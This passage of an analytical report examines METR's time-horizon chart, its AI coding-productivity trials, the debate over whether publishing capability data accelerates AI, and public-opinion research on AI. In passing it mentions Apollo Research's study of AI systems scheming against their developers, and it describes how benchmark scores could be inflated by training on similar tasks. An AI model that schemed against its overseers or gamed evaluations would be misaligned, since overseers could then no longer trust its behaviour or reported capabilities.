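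Kwa and colleagues also reported that result but drew a different conclusion. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields. In a comment at Transformer, which ran his article, Witkin replied that many of those trends rely on guesses about how long the tasks take people, and that companies train heavily for all the benchmarks involved. If so, the agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all be wrong for the same reasons.

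Data from inside AI companies could help settle the question. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people had calculated these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds another source of error. METR did not measure them itself.

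A large gap is compatible with METR's account, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict, which is harder to reconcile with that account. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give a model harder work as it improves. But if the gap keeps widening, a doubling time measured on tidy tasks will be a poor guide to how fast AI is taking over real research.

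## Who used METR's results, and whether publishing them speeds AI up

METR studies AI because it worries that powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, and it wants people to make good decisions about them. Its time-horizon chart has reached many people who make such decisions, including some who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

### Investors, journalists and forecasters

*2026*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia published in January, offered startup founders an investment case that drew on the chart. It calls the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". It estimates that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes, and it uses METR's seven-month doubling time to project that they will manage a full day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. Going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, or 28 months, which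 gives the 2028 date. Reaching a century takes nearly 19 doublings, while METR's original trend covered only about ten. The essay's examples include medicine, law and recruiting, although METR mostly timed software tasks.

In April, *The New York Times* profiled METR in an article that The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). According to the article, optimists used METR's chart to claim that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety used it as evidence of approaching disaster. A writer at *The Atlantic* used it to argue that AI was not a financial bubble.

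Forecasters made more technical use of the chart. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, drew on it to estimate when AI could take over programming. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* used it to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median guess of 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. The chart suits forecasters because they were already asking how fast AI would improve, and they can later check their answers against it.

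AI companies and campaigners used METR's work too. Willison notes that METR contributed to the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, cited the chart in a call for stronger safeguards. This citation is evidence that the chart entered the policy debate, but not that it changed a law.

### A trial of AI coding tools

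METR's other famous result seemed to contradict the chart. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools made programmers faster. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with over a million lines of code on average. The trial had four steps:

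1. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on a given task.
3. The developer did the task, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took, including any corrections after a colleague's review.
4. At the end, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

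Without the coin flip, developers would choose when to use AI. If they used it mostly on easy tasks, it would appear to save time even if it did nothing. Becker and colleagues also used the forecasts to adjust for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

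| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (95% interval 102–139) |

The developers believed AI had cut the time they took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so the evidence for a slowdown is not very strong. The evidence that the developers were mistaken is much stronger, because a 20% reduction is far below the bottom of the interval.

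METR relied on working times that the developers reported themselves. People can usually say how long a task took, but estimating how much time AI saved is harder because they have to imagine doing the same task without it. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

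This is a strong reason to trust measurements over impressions, even those of experts. Developers who had used the tools for months were wrong about the direction of the effect, and so were 88 outside experts, even though METR offered them more money for better predictions. It is also a reason to be wary of the 2026 claim by Anthropic employees that AI made them 12 times faster.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complex, and AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its suggestions were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of them. Several of these causes would matter less to someone starting a new project. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise the result to all programming or to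 later models.

### What the follow-up found

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

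METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to join.

Withholding a few tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no benefit. One participant described avoiding this kind of task. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't say by how much.

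The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One developer recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% only under assumptions its author chose to produce a high estimate. But the *Times* profile reported that METR now thought the real effect was probably a speed-up of about 20%. That is close to METR's figure for the ten returning developers, but the profile left out the much smaller figure for everyone else and the warning that the data were poor.

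METR still believes AI has started to help. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a "material acceleration" from recent models. This is plausible, but the evidence comes partly from conversations with developers, and that kind of evidence misled people in 2025.

METR (2026) also surveyed people about AI's effect on their work and reported the results in May 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the first trial was finding a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both findings could be right. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

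### How each side chose its result

Sceptics cited the first trial as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. Dubach argued in an essay that productivity had not moved although 93% of developers used AI tools. He later added that the trial's slowdown result was valid for its setting but "not a current verdict" on experienced developers. Enthusiasts made the opposite mistake with the follow-up, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected social media posts that presented it as proof of an 18% boost.

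Each side quoted one of METR's published numbers without its limits. The sceptics applied a result about experts on familiar projects in early 2025 to programming in general, and the enthusiasts applied a result from ten people to everyone. METR had published the limits alongside the numbers, which did not prevent this but did let Dubach and Bowley correct the claims. Neither trial can show how much AI helps programmers in December 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since and METR no longer trusts the method.

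### The objection to publishing the trend

The misuse of a result is a smaller worry than the possibility that accurate results do harm. The author of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), who built one of METR's test tasks, argues that the time-horizon chart has probably increased the danger from AI. The argument has four steps:

1. The chart informs investors and AI companies more than the public. Its most influential readers include Sequoia, and the best-known articles about it put no more emphasis on safety than other writing on AI does. People who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do.
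2. Investors and companies profit from faster AI, while everyone else bears much of the risk, from lost jobs to human extinction. Better information for the first group therefore shifts power away from the second.
3. A published trend becomes a target. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies came to treat "Moore's law" as the pace they had to match, because a slower company would fall behind.
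4. METR's trend works in the same way. It helps to cause the progress it describes, even if no company trains its models on METR's tasks.

The author wants evaluators to spend less time measuring general capability and more on tests that encourage safer development, such as tests of how easily people can monitor an AI system. Organisations that responded to such a test would make their systems easier to monitor, which would benefit the public. This is good advice even if the chart doesn't speed AI up. But monitoring tests can't fully replace measurements of capability, because they can't tell a government how soon it needs to act.

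The main reply to this kind of objection came from a METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity in an online discussion. The researcher argued that AI companies already believed AI might soon improve itself and were openly working towards it, but the public did not believe it. On this view, companies learn little from the chart, while the public gets information it lacks. To avoid encouraging a race, METR also did not colour the points by company, published no leaderboard and kept many tasks private.

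The chart was published in March 2025, so it can't have caused the six years of growth it already showed. Growth has been faster since then, which fits the idea that the chart became a target. But METR already suspected an acceleration in 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model late that year. The chart may have added to that acceleration, but the dates don't show that it did.

The comparison with Moore's law is also imperfect. The METR researcher argued that Moore's law probably sped up the chip industry by letting companies plan for the next generation of chips, and that planning a model around a time horizon is much harder. If the chart had become such a target, there should be leaked company plans that aim for, say, a 16-hour horizon by a certain date, and business customers would choose models by their horizons. The researcher saw neither, though companies keep most of their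 plans secret.

The objection is hardest to sustain for governments. The essay's author concedes that governments seem to learn from such data and may serve their citizens better than private companies do. Many safety policies also depend on measurements of capability. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, notes that commitments to act when AI reaches a certain capability rely on accurate tests. Without such tests, a company could pass the agreed threshold without outsiders knowing.

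### What is known about investment

The objection depends heavily on whether the chart brought more money into AI. Sequoia cited the chart in an essay advising founders, but only in one short passage. The essay gives more space to coding agents such as Claude Code, which its authors believed had just crossed a threshold of usefulness. They might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

The larger claims about investment are inferences. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* says the chart probably increased venture funding, because investors follow one another. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, suspects "from many anecdotes" that it influenced significant investment. The *Times* profile goes further, saying that companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in hopes of continuing the chart's upward path, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration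 to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. None of the three identifies an investment made because of the chart.

The profile also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. An employee of an AI company disputed this sort of claim in the same discussion as the METR researcher. The employee said that typical users neither know nor care about benchmark results, and that their company's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR. This is also weak evidence, because an employee has reason to play down a race.

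Companies could also raise their scores without making AI much more useful. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company that trained on cybersecurity contests could therefore raise its measured time horizon, perhaps without meaning to. That would make the chart less accurate, which is a different harm from speeding AI up.

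### An early estimate of the costs and benefits

METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, considered the problem before the chart existed. In 2023 it asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had supported its creation, to explain his views in public. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) accepts that publishing capability data may bring more investment. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration.

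One reason is that faster progress now may mean slower progress later, because companies use up the easy improvements sooner. Christiano guesses that each extra day of AI progress today slows later progress by half a day. He also guesses that a day of preparation is worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful. At double value, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. The result depends entirely on these guesses. He considers anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable for the time gained later, so at the same double value the net effect ranges from a loss of a full day to a gain of 0.8 days.

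Another reason is that public data mostly inform people outside the field, since those who build AI already have a good sense of what it can do. This supports publication if the outsiders who respond are mainly regulators and voters. But Sequoia's partners are outsiders too, and they can invest much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Christiano expects policy to respond more strongly than investment, because many people are already trying to speed AI up and each additional dollar achieves less. Nobody has measured which outsiders act on the data.

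### Openness and the race between developers

Even data that attract no investment could affect how carefully companies compete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about code and science. Publishing code directly helps rivals catch up. A leading company with rivals close behind can't easily pause to make its system safe, because a less careful rival may overtake it.

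Bostrom calls the effect of openness about capabilities "mixed". Openness helps society prepare and lets governments see when and where they might need to take control. But in a model he developed with two colleagues, rivals' knowledge of one another's capabilities makes a race more dangerous, even if they learn nothing about how to build AI. Rivals who learn that they are almost level may cut corners on safety to get slightly ahead.

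Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that this result depends on assuming the more capable developer always wins. In their model, luck also plays a part. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a developer too little to justify the risk of an accident. If it matters somewhat, secrecy is worse than openness, because developers may wrongly believe they are behind and take risks to catch up. Openness is more dangerous only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

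METR's chart probably changes this race very little, because it mostly covers public AI models, which rivals can test for themselves. The models of AI races apply better to METR's study of how fast Anthropic's internal research is moving, which rivals could not have measured on their own. A rival that learns Anthropic has doubled its pace might speed up, or might press for an agreement to slow down.

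### Epoch AI's neutrality and the founders of Mechanize

Epoch AI faces the same objection but is neutral on whether AI should advance. Sevilla writes that its staff are split on the question. Epoch AI will take on work that speeds AI up or slows it down if the main purpose is to improve public understanding. The objection is about effects, though, and a project with that purpose could still speed AI up.

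In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch AI co-founder who had apologised for its secrecy over FrontierMath, announced a company called Mechanize with two other Epoch AI researchers. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say they will build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They hope to achieve this as soon as possible and describe the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, as their potential market.

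People reacted angrily to the announcement. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes the head of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been directly helping to develop more capable AI.

The announcement doesn't prove that, because it doesn't say that Mechanize used Epoch AI's data or unpublished work. It does show that the skills transfer easily. A reinforcement learning environment, like a benchmark, needs tasks and a way to score them. People who know how to write tests that are hard for AI can use the same knowledge to train AI to pass them.

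Staff have also left Epoch AI to work on safety. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, started Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Sevilla sees such departures as natural for a group whose members disagree about AI, and says Epoch AI may negotiate a fair price if former staff want to make money from work they did there. That position is consistent with neutrality, but METR would find it harder to defend, because a chart that made catastrophe more likely would defeat the purpose of its work.

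## What the public knows, and whether information changes its views

People who argue for publishing data on AI assume that those outside the industry lack information and would think or act differently with it. Surveys and experiments from the past few years provide evidence on both assumptions, though most cover only Americans.

### Expectations inside and outside an AI company

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers. The table also draws on a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026).

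| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Workers who think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Average share of their own working time that workers think AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| People using AI at work who say it cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
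| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

According to Park, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about the future. But the public doesn't think AI is a fad. The last row comes from entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. Growth of 5.4% would be more than twice the US average this century.

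The answers about people's own jobs make the disagreement look larger than it is, because Anthropic employs many programmers and researchers, while the American workforce includes nurses, drivers and plumbers. A plumber and a programmer could agree about everything AI will be able to do by 2030 and still give very different answers about their own work. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a better comparison because it means the same thing to everybody.

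Sacher and colleagues calculated the 39% without the members of the public who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of respondents, depending on the question. If they are counted, only about 31% to 34% of the public respondents expected such a discovery. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The staff's answers are not a measure of the truth either. Staff use the strongest models every day, but people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and they profit if the company succeeds. Experts can also be wrong about AI they know well. METR found that experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

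### A question about mathematics

A survey can test knowledge only if its questions have right answers, and few questions about AI do. On 21 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) whether AI would solve problems that the best human mathematicians cannot. That question had a right answer, because AI had already done so. A day earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code.

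YouGov asked about the future, so "yes" could mean that AI had already done it or that it might by 2050. Someone who had never heard of the Riemann hypothesis could say yes, and a well-informed person could say no because Alpöge took part in the proof. A better test of knowledge would ask whether AI has already helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century.

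If asked whether AI can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, many people would probably get it wrong, but so would some experts until recently. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates this ability to about the middle of May 2026. Leslie Ann Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist whose own field is affected, did not believe it until she saw it herself at the end of July. It seems harsh to call the public ignorant for learning this a few months later than she did.

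*Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) calls the announcement on 8 September of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, a turning point. Anthropic's pollster happened to repeat its survey of US adults later that month. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change in any result, while the implied economic growth barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. The samples were large enough that chance alone probably doesn't explain the five-point rise. News of a real achievement may therefore have raised expectations of similar achievements and little else. But the comparison doesn't show how many respondents had heard the news, and other events in those weeks may also have affected their answers.

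### Wary with or without the facts

The evidence about how Americans feel about AI is much better. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that used different wording. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

The share of Americans who are positive about AI depends heavily on the answers a survey offers. Pew found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% chose the middle option. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. A journalist could accurately report either 9% or 34% as the share of Americans who are positive about AI.

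Roser included only surveys with random samples. He excluded polls of panels that anyone can join because one such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. Anthropic's August survey used this kind of panel, so Roser would have excluded it too. Its figures for US adults are probably less precise than readers would expect from a sample of nearly 11,000.

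Public attitudes toward AI reveal little about what people know. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A person could reach that opinion after studying AI benchmarks or after losing a job. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but people can be concerned about a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, and their answers don't show what they think AI can do today.

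Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 75% judged AI to be as good as humans or better at research. Yet oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even where they rated its abilities highly. Their reluctance therefore did not come from underestimating AI.

Many worried people also have first-hand experience. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in May 2026 said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same poll, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and 64% thought it would undermine our sense of purpose. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that over 7,300 surveyed adults expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. Rising AI test scores can't refute that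 worry about jobs, and might well strengthen it.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the idea that people doubt science or technology because they don't understand it, and that better information will remove their doubts. Critics of the idea coined the name, and they often trace the idea to *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report by a Royal Society group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The report told scientists that they had a duty to communicate with the public. It argued that wider understanding would make the country more prosperous, enrich people's lives and improve public and private decisions. Jaime Sevilla similarly claims that people who know more about AI will on average make better decisions.

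The British sociologist Brian Wynne became the best-known critic through his study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England. In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on their hills. The government restricted sheep sales, and its scientists expected the problem to pass within about three weeks. They had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but in the peaty soil of the hills it stayed available to plants, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. Farmers also warned that hill sheep would not thrive in pens, but the scientists penned them on test plots anyway and later abandoned the experiment.

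Wynne argued that the farmers distrusted officials because the officials had made confident statements and then retracted them, and had ignored what the farmers knew about sheep and hills. The distrust did not come from a lack of information, so more leaflets on radioactivity would not have helped.

The evidence on AI doesn't fit the deficit model well either. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited Americans rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, although far more people were using AI by then. AI changed a lot over those years, so this isn't a clean test, but Americans clearly did not become less concerned as AI use spread.

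Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and a separate group of experts, found the experts much more enthusiastic about AI. Knowledge may have made them more favorable, but enthusiasm may also be why they became AI experts. They shared the public's wish for more personal control over AI and its fear that regulation would fall short, so knowledge had not removed those doubts.

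Better information could increase worry. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among US workers and Anthropic staff. If the public adopted the staff's forecasts, it might well become more worried about jobs. The link is only a correlation, but it suggests the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

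The British minister Kanishka Narayan expects shared understanding to build trust and enable adoption, so all this counts more against him than against Sevilla, who doesn't promise that informed people will like AI. But Wynne's point about the farmers' knowledge applies to Epoch AI and similar organisations. A nurse may know that an AI system's summaries leave out what the night shift most needs, and no benchmark will show this unless somebody asks her.

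### What a forecast changes

Surveys can't show whether information changes minds, because people who follow AI closely differ from those who don't in many other ways. An experiment can, by deciding at random who gets the information. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, ran one in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. They assigned people to one of four groups:

- three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060;
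- a control group received no date.

The texts described how machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were. They also rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

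People who read any of the three forecasts were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy did not change. Earlier dates did not cause more worry than later ones, and only the 2060 forecast on its own raised worry about job loss by more than chance could explain. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether people believed the forecasts.

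The experiment could have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Support for a policy that half of them favoured would have had to shift by nearly six points in one group to be distinguishable from chance. A large effect on policy views is unlikely, but a shift of two or three points, which can matter in an election, is possible.

People became more concerned after receiving the information, but they did not ask for anything different. This should worry anyone who expects alarming information to produce political pressure. Perhaps people did not think retraining or a basic income would help, or their opinions about those policies had little to do with AI.

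But the experiment tested forecasts rather than measurements. A reader can dismiss a prediction about 2030 as guesswork, whereas anyone can check a claim about what AI does today by trying it or asking someone who has. Participants also read one short text once, but published data may have their effect through years of news coverage, or through a few officials who study them closely. And the experiment took place before most of the progress that the data now record. A worker who was unmoved by a forecast in 2024 might respond differently to a measurement showing that AI can do most of her tasks.

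### What selected facts change

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave people information closer to published data. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other measures. Others read that using AI for every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Half of each group read that the figures came from a scientist, and half that they came from a news article. A control group read nothing.

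Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer compared with the control group.

| Question | Text on energy savings | Text on energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (may be chance) | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-run heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
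| Will you use chatbots more in the next six months? | −0.6 (may be chance) | −9.3 |

Both texts cited real publications, and they pushed beliefs about AI and the environment roughly 50 points apart. A reader's opinion can therefore depend heavily on which accurate figure they see first. Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

Views on regulation moved much less than beliefs. The text on energy use changed beliefs by 29 points but support for stricter rules by only about five. Even the five-point change is fragile, because it would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance in an ordinary two-sided test. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance and tested only for that direction.

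Readers also applied the information to things it did not cover. The text about savings in buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, and Brodeur and colleagues suspect that consumers treat very different technologies as a single thing, "AI". Readers may generalize from capability data in the same way. Some took METR's time-horizon chart, which mostly covers software tasks, as a measure of AI in general.

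People who read a text also rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by roughly four to five points. They may have realised how little they knew, which could be a good result for a public information campaign.

Brodeur's texts probably changed beliefs more than Menon and Zhang's because people had weaker opinions to begin with. The control group's average on the environmental question was 8.5, close to neutral, whereas most people already have a view about the security of their own job. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about the subject of the text right after people had read it. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week, or what would have happened if people had read both texts, as they might over a month of news.

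### What different users want to know

People may also ignore data on AI because it covers what other people want to know. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Respondents said how important 13 kinds of transparency were, from source citations to independent audits, and whether each was available in a tool they used.

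| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Chose sources among the three most useful features for a simple question | 72% | 48% | 55% |

System cards, in which companies describe a model's tests, limits and risks, are among the main products of the transparency movement, but most users have never heard of them. A company could therefore greatly improve its disclosure, and earn a better score for it, without most users noticing.

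All three groups most wanted to know whether AI's output is accurate and whether their personal data are safe. Users mainly want information about the answer in front of them, such as where a claim came from and how certain the model is. A league table doesn't show whether a particular answer, such as one about a patient's medicine, is right. The share of users who wanted to know what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44% when Smith and colleagues described a question about health.

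Builders who had to choose between models showed more interest in information about the system as a whole, such as audits, benchmarks and training data. The share who put at least one such item in their top three rose from 56% to 77%. This fits the pattern *Full Disclosure* describes, in which people use information when it suits a decision they are already making.

The sample limits how far these figures generalise. Most users and builders came from Prolific, and the researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts. The survey also recorded whether people thought a feature was available, so some of the missing information may exist where users never look, though the effect on them is much the same as if it didn't exist.

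### Whether people can read the charts

These surveys and experiments measured expectations, feelings, policy preferences and demand for information, but none showed people a chart of AI progress and asked them what it meant. This omission matters because people who see a chart and don't change their minds may have understood it and disagreed, or they may have misread it.

The public may well misread METR's time-horizon chart, which has a logarithmic scale. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of Covid-19 deaths and asked which of two weeks had more deaths. About 84% answered correctly when the graph had an ordinary scale, compared with about 41% when it had a logarithmic one. METR's chart also measures something less familiar than deaths.

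This would not be hard to test. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of material like what they might find online. Epoch AI or METR could put one of its charts in such a packet and add a few questions with right answers, such as whether a model with a two-hour time horizon can be relied on to finish a two-hour task. Some participants could get the same data in a plain sentence instead. If they answered more questions correctly, the organisation could print that sentence above the chart.
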